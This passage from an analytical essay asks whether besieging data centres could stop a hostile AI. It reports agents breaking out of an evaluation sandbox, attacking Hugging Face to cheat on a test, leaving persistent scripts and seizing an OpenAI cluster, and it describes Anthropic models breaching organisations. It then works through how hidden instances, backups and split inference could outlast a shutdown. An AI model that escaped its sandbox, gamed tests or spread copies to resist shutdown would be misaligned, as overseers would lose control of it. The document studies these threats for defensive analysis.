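In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. It ran them without their usual safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. From 8 July agents found ways onto the internet, and from 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, looking for ways to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models,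 later sent investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

These were real systems with real defences, so the incident partly addresses the concern that Palisade's targets were easy. But the agents broke in to get information, not to install a model as Palisade's agents did. Neither case shows an AI installing itself on a well-defended server.

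The models themselves were running in OpenAI's internal evaluation environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that carry out the actions a model chooses. When the agents got out of the sandbox, their commands began to take effect on other companies' machines, but OpenAI's computers were still doing the inference. The agents left a small script on Hugging Face's servers that depended on the models for commands, checking for new ones every five seconds and sending back the results.

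Establishing that no weights left is harder. OpenAI doesn't address the question directly in its account of the attack and its response, and METR did not examine it because the extent of the breach was outside the scope of its investigation. The files that OpenAI describes the agents moving are far too small to be the weights of a leading model. One of the larger ones was 731 MB, less than a hundredth of the size of Mistral Small 4. The agents' recorded reasoning was about passing the test, and nothing in it suggests a plan to survive outside OpenAI. However, by 19 July agents had gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and had obtained access tokens for its store of cloud secrets. OpenAI has since tightened access to its weights. The weights most likely stayed where they were, but this conclusion rests on the absence of any report that they left.

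#### Whether switching off the models would have stopped the attack

If the models were running only at OpenAI, stopping inference there would have stopped every agent. This is consistent with METR's finding that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators it had identified, stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply. METR doesn't know why those runs ended, and it thinks the agents' lack of useful results also contributed to the drop.

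Hugging Face could only limit the agents' reach. It cut off their access on 13 July, which ended the attack on its systems, but agents continued to attack OpenAI's research systems until 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations after an alert that day. It reported that all workloads using that family of research models had been shut down by 23 July, and it halted all remaining training and inference with the main model on 25 July. In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) added that it had encrypted that model and restricted access to it.

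OpenAI could do this because it controlled all the machines involved. Those machines may have been in more than one building, so an army surrounding a single data centre might have stopped some of the agents and missed others. Even OpenAI missed another version from the same family, which it found still running with little traffic on 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown. A besieger without the company's records would find it much harder to account for every copy.

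A besieger would also have struggled to identify which building to surround. The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies* reports that the agents had taken over a sandbox on another company's infrastructure and used it as their base for the whole campaign. Someone tracing the attack back from Hugging Face would have reached that sandbox first, and seizing it would have removed a relay but left the models running. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but the two companies only realised they were investigating the same event on 20 July, when they compared stolen credentials.

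Switching off the models did not remove what they had left behind. Some agents had set up programs that would send information to the others after their own runs had ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code from the earlier attack in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. A siege could likewise stop every instance of an AI and still leave passwords and notes outside for another AI to use.

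#### The incidents at Anthropic

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems.

The model could reach the 15 systems, but this does not show that its weights were copied to any of them. Software packages are usually far too small to hold a leading model's weights, and this one could have carried out instructions on those machines without containing any part of Mythos 5. If all the inference ran on servers Anthropic controlled, as one would expect in a test of its own models, Anthropic could have stopped the models by switching them off there, though the victims would still have had to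 remove the package. Only Anthropic's records of outgoing data could show for certain that no weights left.

#### Unauthorised copies inside a company

An AI can also spread to more machines without leaving the company that developed it. It might start extra instances of itself on the company's servers and hide them among thousands of legitimate ones. It would not have to get the weights past the company's outer defences, and the servers would already have suitable chips and software. If the company had several data centres, an instance hidden in one could survive a siege of another.

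METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents could plausibly start an unauthorised deployment inside a company but probably could not sustain it against active countermeasures. This is somewhat reassuring for a company that is looking for hidden instances and can shut down any of its own machines. Troops surrounding a single data centre do not control the machines in the company's other buildings, so they would need the company's cooperation or would have to seize those buildings too.

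## What strikes on data centres in 2026 destroyed and what backups saved

Cloud companies, which rent out computing and storage over the internet, usually keep important data in more than one building so that a fire or power cut in one doesn't stop their customers' services. Two wars tested this arrangement in 2026. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March, and Ukrainian drones hit three belonging to the Russian company Yandex in October.

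These attacks hit data centres running ordinary cloud services, such as banking apps, taxi bookings and company databases, rather than a hostile AI. The owners of these services all wanted them running again. The attackers bombed the sites from the air and never surrounded them. The attacks are still useful evidence because they show what happens to software and data when a site suddenly stops working.

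### Iran's strikes on Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones. Each zone has its own power supply and is far enough from the others that one accident shouldn't stop two of them. Fortune (2026) quoted Mike Chapple, who teaches IT at the University of Notre Dame, as saying that Amazon generally sets up its services so that losing a single data centre would matter relatively little.

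In the first days of March, after American and Israeli air strikes on Iran, drones directly struck two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region. Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* reports that the third kept working, though with some faults. A drone also damaged an Amazon facility in Bahrain when it hit nearby. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

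Amazon's design could cope with losing one zone but not two at once. A customer whose only copies were in the two struck zones lost access to both. Bahrain also lost two zones, but over a longer period. On 2 March Amazon told customers there that they could start replacement machines in an undamaged Bahrain zone or in another region, according to a notice archived in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). In April a second Bahrain zone failed and the whole region went offline, so anyone who had moved to that zone had to move again.

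At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several more months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). More than six months after the strikes, Amazon had restored five services at each location, while over 130 remained disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

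On 15 September 2026 Amazon announced that some of the data was gone. Copies of the announcement on outage-tracking websites carry other dates because they show when each website saved the text. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) says Amazon posted it on 15 September. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), published on the 16th, says Amazon posted it on Tuesday, the 15th. *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) appeared on the 15th.

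Amazon said that it could not restore anything held only in one of the three UAE zones, and that it was still working on the other two. It said that it also could not restore anything held only in the Bahrain region. Data with a copy in another region was safe. According to the full text of Amazon's statement on StatusGator, most customers had resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that they could still reach. Amazon gave no figure for "most", and it had an interest in making the losses sound small.

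Careem, a Dubai company whose app handles taxi rides, food delivery and groceries, was one of the quickest to recover. Developments Today reported that it moved to other servers overnight. On Tuesday 3 March, about two days after the first strike, one of its founders confirmed that its services were back, according to International Business Times UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes*. Once Careem had moved, an army holding the ruined building for the next six months would have had no effect on it.

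The business news publisher EnterpriseAM got its website back by moving it to another Amazon location, but some data was missing and staff had to restore it by hand from computers in their office. On the same morning, the app of ADCB, a large bank in Abu Dhabi, was still down.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Yandex runs Russia's best-known search engine, taxi, payment and cloud services, and the AI model YandexGPT. It had five large data centres. Ukrainian drones shut down its Sasovo data centre on 8 October, partly disabled the Kaluga one on 9 October and shut down the Vladimir one on 11 October. Tatar-inform's *«Яндекс» не может восстановить почти 3% данных клиентов Cloud после атак БПЛА* lists their capacities as about 12, 63 and 40 megawatts of electrical power, the usual measure of a data centre's size.

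The damage to Yandex's services grew with each site hit. After the first strike, Yandex said its main consumer services were unaffected, although its cloud customers had problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. The third strike disrupted more than 80 services, including the interface that other companies use to access YandexGPT, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. This fits an assessment that a source familiar with Yandex's systems gave the news outlet The Bell, as relayed in UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*. The source said Yandex could lose one data centre without serious consequences, but losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could endanger its core services. A drone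 also hit a data centre belonging to VK, another Russian internet company, on 18 October, and VK said its services kept running normally.

Yandex recovered faster than Amazon's Gulf regions. It opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which its engineers say normally takes months, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). *Yandex Cloud запустил новую площадку и восстановил доступ к 90,47% данных* (2026) reported that three competing cloud companies agreed to host Yandex's stranded customers. Yandex's taxi and food delivery services were back on 19 October and the main payment functions by the end of the month, according to Expert's *«Яндекс» заявил о невозможности восстановить часть данных в Yandex Cloud*.

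Yandex said that by November it had recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. It said the other 2.84% was lost for good because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* reported that customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing.

The 97% includes data that survived on drives inside the damaged buildings, so it does not measure how much data had a backup. On Yandex's file-storage service, for example, engineers spent several weeks rebuilding racks of drives and piecing together damaged files, Vedomosti reported. By 30 November they had not confirmed that any file had lost all its copies. A strike that stops a data centre can therefore leave much of its data intact. Anyone trying to eliminate an AI would still have to find and destroy the drives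 holding its weights.

Yandex's AI tools were available again by 23 October, so the models behind them had presumably survived. Early reports suggested that the strikes had disabled all three of the supercomputers on which Yandex trains its models, at Sasovo and Vladimir. Yandex later said that they were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites, according to UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground*. Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed this. If it is true, Yandex could move its most valuable machines because the attackers never held the ground. A siege has an advantage over an air strike here, because troops surrounding the buildings could have stopped Yandex from taking the machines away.

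### Running duplicates and backups

How fast a service recovers depends mostly on whether a copy elsewhere is already running. If that copy receives the same updates as the original, the network can send requests to it when the original fails, and users may notice only a short delay. In the March notice about Bahrain archived by Pingoru, Amazon said that some of its services had shifted traffic away from the damaged zone and were already recovering. But virtual machines and disks tied to that zone had no duplicate elsewhere, so their owners had to wait for repairs or start again from saved snapshots.

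A running duplicate costs roughly as much as the original because it needs its own machines, with enough spare capacity to take on the extra work. Yandex appears to have had enough spare capacity to cover the loss of one site but not three.

A backup is cheaper but takes longer to use. Someone has to find the latest usable version, obtain suitable machines, load the data and start the software. Obtaining the machines may be the hardest step after a large attack, because many customers need replacements at once. A source quoted by the newspaper Kommersant thought that new equipment for Yandex could take up to six months to arrive, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones*.

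A backup also cannot restore anything added after it was made. The weights rarely change once training is over, but the state of the instances changes constantly.

#### An example with a daily backup

Take the data centre from earlier with 500 instances working on one project. Every midnight it saves their state to a computer in another city, which also has the weights. At 6 p.m. on the thirtieth day, a strike destroys the building. Each instance loses 18 hours of work, or 500 × 18 = 9,000 instance-hours in total. Suppose it then takes three days to find machines and start the backup. If the work divides evenly among the new instances, the project gets back to where it was after:

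delay = time to restart + instance-hours lost ÷ number of new instances

With 500 new instances, the total delay is 72 hours plus 18 hours to repeat the lost work, or 3.75 days. But the person restarting the project may not find enough chips for 500. One tested set-up of 16 chips served 56 instances at once. With 56 instances, repeating the lost work takes about 161 hours, which brings the total delay to 9.7 days, and the project then runs at about a ninth of its old speed.

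| What exists outside the site | Work lost per instance | Delay before the project is back where it was |
|---|---|---|
| Running duplicate of all 500 instances, fully up to date | almost none | seconds or minutes |
| Daily backup, with machines for 500 instances | 18 hours | 3.75 days |
| Daily backup, with machines for 56 instances | 18 hours | 9.7 days |
| Weights only, with machines for 500 instances | almost 30 days | almost 33 days |

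With daily backups, a strike at a random time would destroy an average of 12 hours of work per instance, half the interval between backups. Hourly backups would reduce that to 30 minutes and would need very little storage if the state is mostly text. Finding and starting machines takes three of the 3.75 days in the second row, so a besieger would gain more from keeping hardware away from whoever has the backup than from timing the attack well.

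The restored instances would also be wrong about what had happened since the backup. An instance that sent an email at noon would have no record of it and might send it again. One that changed a password in the afternoon would try the old one and be locked out. Human engineers can usually sort out such problems after an outage, as EnterpriseAM's staff did with their missing data. Restored instances might manage it too, but it would take time and could draw attention to them.

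A backup doesn't help if it was in the building that was destroyed, or in another one that fails soon afterwards, as in Bahrain. Yandex now advises its customers to make backups regularly and to keep at least one in a separate place.

### How owners responded to the strikes

After the strikes, data centre owners began planning to spread out their machines and protect the buildings better. The UAE had announced a single 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi for AI data centres, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. It will now probably build a network of sites across the country instead, according to four of the sources for Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Officials are considering putting some sites underground, and those with the most sensitive data inside mountains. They also want air defences, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling.

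These plans are not final. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster, is expected to stay where it is with some extra protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going ahead as planned. Iran had already threatened the site in April, in a video that included a purported map of its location.

Russia's minister for digital development, Maksut Shadayev, has urged companies to move their data centres underground instead of abroad. His ministry's guidance, published in late October, also recommends using rock formations, bunkers and backups, UA.News reported. Underground data centres cost 30–40% more than ordinary ones, and experts expect Russia to build only five to ten of them by 2031, each with a capacity of 5 to 10 megawatts. They would total at most 100 megawatts, less than the roughly 115 megawatts of the three Yandex sites that Ukraine hit, so most Russian computing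 would stay above ground.

A Russian decree of 2 November may matter sooner. According to Vedomosti, it requires commercial data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity for a list of approved services in case of attacks or internet shutdowns. Those services would then have machines to restart on after a strike, which owners of backups tend to lack.

Dispersal makes a siege harder, because troops have to surround several sites at once. (Whether a single model could run across all of them is a separate question.) Putting a data centre underground protects it from drones but not from encirclement, because it still needs power, cooling and data cables from outside and has only a few entrances. The Hamas fighters in the tunnels under Rafah had much the same problem. Backup power would let the data centre hold out longer, but only while the fuel lasted.

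Strikes can also lead owners to move data abroad. The UAE normally has strict rules about keeping companies' data in the country, but it let some organisations move theirs abroad while Amazon repaired its sites, The Wall Street Journal reported. Some Russian companies have looked at data centres in Kazakhstan, according to TechRadar. If the owner of an AI moved copies abroad after a first attack, the besieger would need help from more governments to reach every copy.

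### Who controls the copy

Amazon's and Yandex's customers recovered quickly partly because nobody with access to their data was trying to stop them. Amazon helped its customers move to other regions, and Yandex's competitors made room for Yandex's customers. The people who hold a hostile AI's backups might also want to contain it.

Suppose a developer loses control of a model in one data centre and has the weights stored in another. The stored copy is still within the besieger's reach if the developer is cooperating, because the developer can leave it switched off, encrypt it or delete it. The same goes for a copy held by a government on the besieger's side. Such copies don't satisfy premise 3 of the argument against besieging an AI, which requires a copy out of the besieger's reach. They help the AI only if their holders start them or lose control of them.

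Someone holding a copy of the AI might start it deliberately. A government could want the model for its own purposes, or a developer could believe it had fixed the fault and be eager to win back its customers. A copy could also take over by accident. Cloud systems with running duplicates are designed to shift work to another site automatically when one fails, so a besieger who cut the power without warning the operator could move the AI's work to another city. The operator would need to turn off this automatic switching first.

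Automatic backups create a similar problem. Since the strikes, Yandex has backed up new virtual machines by default, although customers can opt out. This protects data well against drone strikes, but a customer may have a copy of a model without having decided to make one. Anyone trying to account for every copy would have to check these backups too.

The holder of a backup could also lose control of it. A disconnected drive in a safe is hard for an AI to reach, but an AI that steals the right passwords might be able to start a backup on the developer's own network. The agents' takeover of an OpenAI research cluster in July makes this a realistic worry. A copy held by a thief or an accomplice is even worse for the besieger, since that person may want to start it and has a reason to hide it.

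A model sold as a commercial service may already be running in many data centres when the siege begins. Taking one would leave the others working, and unlike backups, the copies there already have chips, power and software. But each of the other sites has an operator who can switch the model off. If those operators all agree to do so, the besieger needs troops only at the site where nobody can or will.

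A warning from a foreign government might not persuade an operator to shut down a popular model, because doing so would interrupt the work of everyone who relies on it. An operator may also overlook a copy, as OpenAI did in July.

The besieger may not need to switch off every copy. If the besieged AI is dangerous because of its training, copies with the same weights may be dangerous too, even if they are currently answering customers' questions normally. If the danger comes from the besieged instances' instructions or state, the copies serving customers may be harmless, and the besieger would mainly need to stop the instances inside from sending their state to the ones outside. The besieger might not know at first which case it faced, so switching off the other copies until it found out would be safer.

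## Running one model across several sites

A complete copy of a model in another city can take over after a strike because it needs nothing from the destroyed building. Engineers can also split one running model across machines at several sites, with each site holding only part of the weights. This is called *distributed inference*. A model split this way needs all of its parts to run, so taking one building may be enough to stop it.

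### How a token passes through the stages

A language model consists of layers, which process each token one after another. To run a model with 80 layers across eight sites, an operator can divide the layers into eight stages and put ten layers at each site. Producing one token then works like this:

1. The first site turns the latest token into a long list of numbers and runs it through layers 1 to 10.
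2. It sends the result to the second site, which applies layers 11 to 20 and sends its own result to the third, and so on down the chain.
3. The eighth site applies the last ten layers and picks the next token.
4. It sends that token back to the first site, and the next round begins.

When a model runs in stages across several sites, a missing stage stops the computation. *Petals* (2022) describes an early system for running large models on volunteers' computers, in which the user's machine must find servers that together hold all the layers before it can generate anything.

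The messages between sites are small. For a model the size of GPT-3, the data sent for each token takes up about 24 KB, according to *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the same system. A 100-megabit connection can send that in two milliseconds. Travel time matters more, because the data for every token has to pass through all the sites in turn.

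Other ways of dividing a model need many more trips between sites. Machines that split each layer between them have to exchange results within every layer, which is why the decentralised AI company Prime Intellect rules this out for public networks in *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025). Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a layer contains many small sub-networks (the experts) and each token uses only a few. Putting the experts at different sites takes one round trip per layer. *GenomeOcean Anywhere* (2026) compares this with splitting the layers into two stages, using a model that generates DNA sequences and a simulated round trip of 40 milliseconds. A token took 1.07 seconds with the experts spread out and 0.154 seconds with the two stages.

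With several complete copies, each site runs all 80 layers itself and needs nothing from the others to produce a token. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026), presented in July, describes a program that pools people's machines. The program runs the whole model on one machine if it fits and splits it only when it has to. A user far from that machine waits a little longer for the first token, but the rest of the text arrives at full speed.

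### The cost in speed

Each stage has to wait for the one before it, so the delays add up:

time per token = number of links × delay per link + computing time

Eight stages have eight links, counting the one from the last site back to the first. If each link takes 50 milliseconds, the links add 400 milliseconds per token, and a single text can grow by at most 2.5 tokens per second, however fast the chips are. Prime Intellect counts the return link, but *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (2025) leaves it out, which would give 350 milliseconds and 2.9 tokens per second.

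At 2.5 tokens per second, a 1,000-token email takes nearly seven minutes to write. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning during a task would need 11 hours.

This limit applies to each text separately. While the numbers for one text are travelling, the sites can work on others. The 500 instances from the earlier example could together produce up to 1,250 tokens per second over the same eight links, if every site had enough memory and computing power for 500 texts. A split model could still do a lot of work that divides into parallel tasks, such as writing thousands of fraudulent emails. It would be much worse at a task that requires one long series of steps, or at reacting quickly to what the besieger does.

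Smaller machines make the problem worse because they require more stages. Suppose an AI could find only gaming computers, each at a different site and with 24 GB of graphics memory. The 610 GB version of Mistral Large 4 would need at least 26 of them, and with a delay of 50 milliseconds per link, the model would generate a single text at less than 0.8 tokens per second.

### Measured speeds

In 2023 Borzunov and colleagues used Petals to run BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, across 14 servers in Europe and North America. The model generated 0.83 tokens per second for a single text. On three data-centre chips in one server it generated 2.46, partly because the 14 servers had slower chips.

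They also ran the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on three servers, with simulated network conditions. Reducing the bandwidth from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second made no difference for short texts. Raising the round-trip time from under 5 milliseconds to 100 slowed the model from 2.29 to 1.57 tokens per second. The formula closely predicts this slowdown. Each token requires four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds: from the user's machine to the first server, twice between servers, and back to the user. Together, the trips add 200 milliseconds, and the measured time per token rose from 437 to 637 milliseconds.

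BloomBee, a successor built on the Petals code, is faster mainly because it handles many texts at once. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a 30-billion-parameter model on three chips in California, New Jersey and Canada. With 32 texts in progress, BloomBee produced 108 tokens per second in total, or only about 3.4 per text, while Petals produced 89 in total on the same machines. BloomBee compresses the data and splits the 32 texts into smaller groups, so a chip can work on one group while another group's results are travelling. When bandwidth was limited to 20 megabits per second, about the speed of a poor home connection, it still produced 67 tokens per second.

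Parallax, another recent system, ran a 32-billion-parameter model on seven machines in several data centres, with an average delay of only 10 milliseconds between them. Tong, Jiang and colleagues (*Parallax*, 2025) report that it completed 0.40 requests per second in the heaviest test, compared with 0.11 for an older system.

Much larger models have run in pieces too. In July 2025, Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) announced four million worked answers to reasoning problems. The company had produced them partly by splitting the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-0528 across machines lent by contributors around the world, who supplied more than 1,250 chips within three days. Distributed inference suits producing a dataset because nobody is waiting for any particular answer.

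*Cascadia* (2026) describes eleven ordinary PCs, each with 64 GB of memory, that together ran a model with 975 billion parameters. They produced about 60 tokens per second in total across 88 texts, or about 0.7 per text. The test does not show how fast such a model would run with its stages in distant cities.

Speculative decoding can raise the limit for a single text. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one trip down the chain, keeping those that pass. Two groups invented the method independently and reported that it generated text two to three times as fast, according to *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026). If each trip yielded three tokens on average, the eight-stage limit would rise from 2.5 to 7.5 tokens per second.

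The drawback is that every guess, even a wrong one, has to cross every link. When Chen and colleagues tried speculative decoding on 32 texts at once, it raised total speed by 12.5% on a very fast data-centre network. At 250 megabits per second, it reduced the speed from 95 to 75 tokens per second, even after they removed the least likely guesses. Speculative decoding should work better on a single text, because each trip carries far less data.

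### Dispersal and redundancy

Dispersal means putting a model's parts in more places, and redundancy means having more than one of each part. A split model can be dispersed without being redundant, which makes it easier to stop than a complete copy in one building.

To see this, suppose that each site has a probability *q* of surviving an attack and that the losses are independent. If *r* sites hold a given stage, the stage is lost only if all of them are, which has a probability of (1 − *q*)^*r*. The stage therefore survives with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*r*. A model with *s* stages needs all of them, so:

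probability that the model survives = (1 − (1 − *q*)^*r*)^*s*

If *q* = 0.5, a complete copy at one site has a 50% chance of surviving. If the operator splits the model into eight stages at eight sites, with one holder for each stage, the chance falls to 0.5^8, or 0.4%. With three holders for each stage, which takes 24 machines at 24 sites, the chance is 34%.

Suppose the operator instead uses the same 24 machines to run three complete copies, each on eight machines at its own site. The AI survives if at least one site does, which has a probability of 87.5%. To match that, the split model would need six holders for each stage, or 48 machines at 48 sites.

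The gap is smaller when attacks rarely succeed. If each site has a 90% chance of surviving, the eight-stage model has a 43% chance of surviving with one holder per stage and a 99.2% chance with three. With three complete copies, the chance that at least one survives is 99.9%.

#### Replacing a lost stage

Petals can recover when a machine disappears in the middle of a text. The user's machine keeps a record of what it sent to each stage. If a server fails, the user's machine sends that record to another server with the same layers. Borzunov and colleagues tested this on a smaller version of BLOOM with four stages, making 1% of the transmissions fail. For texts of 128 tokens, the model processed 3.4 tokens per second, compared with 0.18 for the usual method, which starts the text again after each failure. But this recovery works only if another server already holds the failed server's layers.

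The surviving machines can also take over different stages. If no complete chain is left, Parallax redistributes the layers among the remaining machines, as Tong and colleagues describe, and Petals has a similar procedure. The survival formula doesn't account for this. But a machine needs a stage's weights to take it over, so if the only copies were at the lost sites, that stage remains missing.

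An operator could avoid that by storing the complete weights file on a disk at every site, even though each machine loads only its own stage into its chips' memory. With 24 sites and *q* = 0.5, there is a 97% chance that at least eight sites survive, and any eight could run the whole model. This is safer than running three complete copies at three sites, because each of the 24 disks is a backup. Disk space is also much cheaper than chips. So a model too large for any one site can be very hard to stop if many sites store its full weights.

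#### When the losses are not independent

The formula fails when one event can take out several sites together, for instance because they share a power supply, a cloud account or a network connection. If all the sites always survive or fall together, every arrangement has the same 50% chance of surviving. Shared weaknesses therefore make extra copies less valuable than the formula implies, and make a split model without spare holders less fragile.

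Suppose a cloud company has a 20% chance of closing the account on which all the machines run. If the chance that at least one of the three complete copies survives is otherwise 87.5%, the overall chance is 0.8 × 87.5%, or 70%. Adding more copies on the same account could never raise it above 80%.

Cutting the network between sites stops a model that is split across them, even if every machine is undamaged, but complete copies can keep running without contact with each other.

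Human attackers also choose their targets and can hit more than one site, as Iran did with Amazon's zones in the UAE. A besieger who knew how a model was split would target the stage with the fewest holders.

### How many sites the besieger has to take

Besieging one site does not stop the AI if a complete copy is running elsewhere, or if other sites hold every stage of the model that the besieged site holds. If only the besieged site has a particular stage, the siege stops the whole model.

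| Arrangement | Sites | Chance of survival if each site has a 50% chance | Fewest sites the besieger has to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete copy | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| Eight stages, one holder each | 8 | 0.4% | any 1 of the 8 |
| Eight stages, three holders each | 24 | 34% | 3 that hold the same stage |
| Three complete copies | 3 | 87.5% | all 3 |
| Eight stages, with the full weights on disk at all 24 sites | 24 | 97% | any 17 |

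Premise 2 of the argument against besieging an AI is that a siege of one site affects only what is at that site. The eight-stage model with one holder per stage is an exception. Troops around one building would halt the machines in the other seven, even if those were in countries the besieger could never enter. The besieger could also choose the easiest of the eight to surround. But anyone with a backup of the missing stage could load it onto another machine and restart the model. The instances could then continue where they stopped if their text was stored outside the besieged site.

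With three holders for each stage, the besieger has to take three sites, the same number as with three complete copies. But the besieger can choose among eight groups of three and avoid any that includes a well-defended site, whereas with three complete copies it has to take all three sites, even the best-defended one.

To make that choice, the besieger has to know what each site holds, which is easier to find out when the model is split. Each site needs the address of the next one to send its results there. In both Petals and Parallax, the machines also publish the layers they hold in a shared directory, so troops who captured one working machine might be able to look up the rest. Complete copies don't need to communicate, and capturing one might reveal nothing about where the others are.

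## Whether a besieged copy has reason to surrender

Many sieges end in an agreement because the besieger can offer to spare the people inside. Assumption 4, that the defender would rather yield than face destruction, describes most human garrisons well enough. It is less clear what an AI stands to lose if somebody holds a copy of its weights in another country.

Whether a besieged instance has reason to surrender depends on what it values. An instance that cares only about some outcome, such as finishing a project, can accept its own end if another copy will finish the work. An instance that values its own continuation stands to lose as much as a person does, however many copies survive. An instance that values its state, such as the results of a month's research, needs a recent backup of that state, because the weights alone would not preserve it.

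### Whether a copy would accept its own end

Most writing on this subject is about whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology for scanning a human brain and running it as software. The owner of an emulation could copy or delete it like any other program.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. His main reason is that a group might multiply its output several times by saving an emulation at its most alert, starting a fresh copy for each short task and deleting that copy afterwards. Emulations that cared mainly about themselves would try to escape deletion, so groups whose members accepted it would outcompete them.

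Shulman gives two reasons why an emulation might accept deletion. The first is the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological connection to a future person. Someone who holds this view may think being deleted and replaced by a copy made last night is no worse than forgetting an evening out. The second is loyalty to a cause. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies took over her commitments.

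Shulman imagines a power that can destroy its rival in a first strike but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Inhabitants who care about their own survival would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace its lost members as it built new hardware, so the threat of retaliation might not deter it. For the same reason, a besieger's threat to destroy nine of an AI's ten sites might not make it surrender.

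The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar view of individual deaths. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he wrote that soldiers with recent backups need not fear death, and that their commanders would lose only bodies and brains. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he expects emulations to regard a copy that ends after a short task as a part of themselves they choose not to remember. But he thinks they would still fear the destruction of war. He predicts that they will all live in a few giant cities, and Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that a few large bombs could then kill the entire population. The bombs could also destroy any backups stored in those cities, so backups would be reassuring only if they were kept out of range.

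Other writers reject the idea that a backup makes death harmless. Responding to Hanson's discussion of soldiers, Exolymph (2016) objects that going back to an earlier copy is not the same as continuing to live. According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), even some supporters of brain emulation believe that a copy immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending it would be a death. By contrast, Holden Karnofsky says on his blog Cold Takes that he would be fine with being vaporised if a copy of him appeared somewhere else.

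Philosophers are split too. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Shulman notes that the question covered only a copy that replaces the original. But a besieged instance may have to consider a copy that has been running separately for months. In *Never forget where you came from*, Moore and Gottlieb summarise Parfit's answer, which is that I can have as much reason to care about such a copy as about my own future, even though the copy isn't me.

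The besieger needs to know which view the instance will act on, but doesn't have to settle the argument itself. Shulman's argument about competition may carry over to language models, since he applied it to intelligent software in general in a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. An instance of a language model normally stops when its task is finished, and few customers would want one that resisted. But a model that readily stops when people ask might also surrender when they ask. Shulman's superorganism is hard to coerce because its members accept deletion for the sake of aims they share.

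### Whether the outside copy would carry on

An instance willing to die for an outcome needs a copy elsewhere that wants the same outcome. Shulman worries that copies would come to want different things as their experiences diverged. He proposes that each copy agree in advance to be deleted after a short time, before its values have changed much, and replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state.

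Hanson disputes this in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that copies doing different jobs adapt to them, and that there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. Constantly replacing the copies would keep their values the same but make the group worse at innovating. He also doubts that shared values guarantee coordination, and he thinks property rights and contracts could achieve most of the gains Shulman describes. In *The Age of Em* he expects copies of one person to trust each other more than identical twins do, but he also expects newly copied teams to develop separate cultures quickly. In 1994 he thought that some families of copies would be loyal while others fought constantly.

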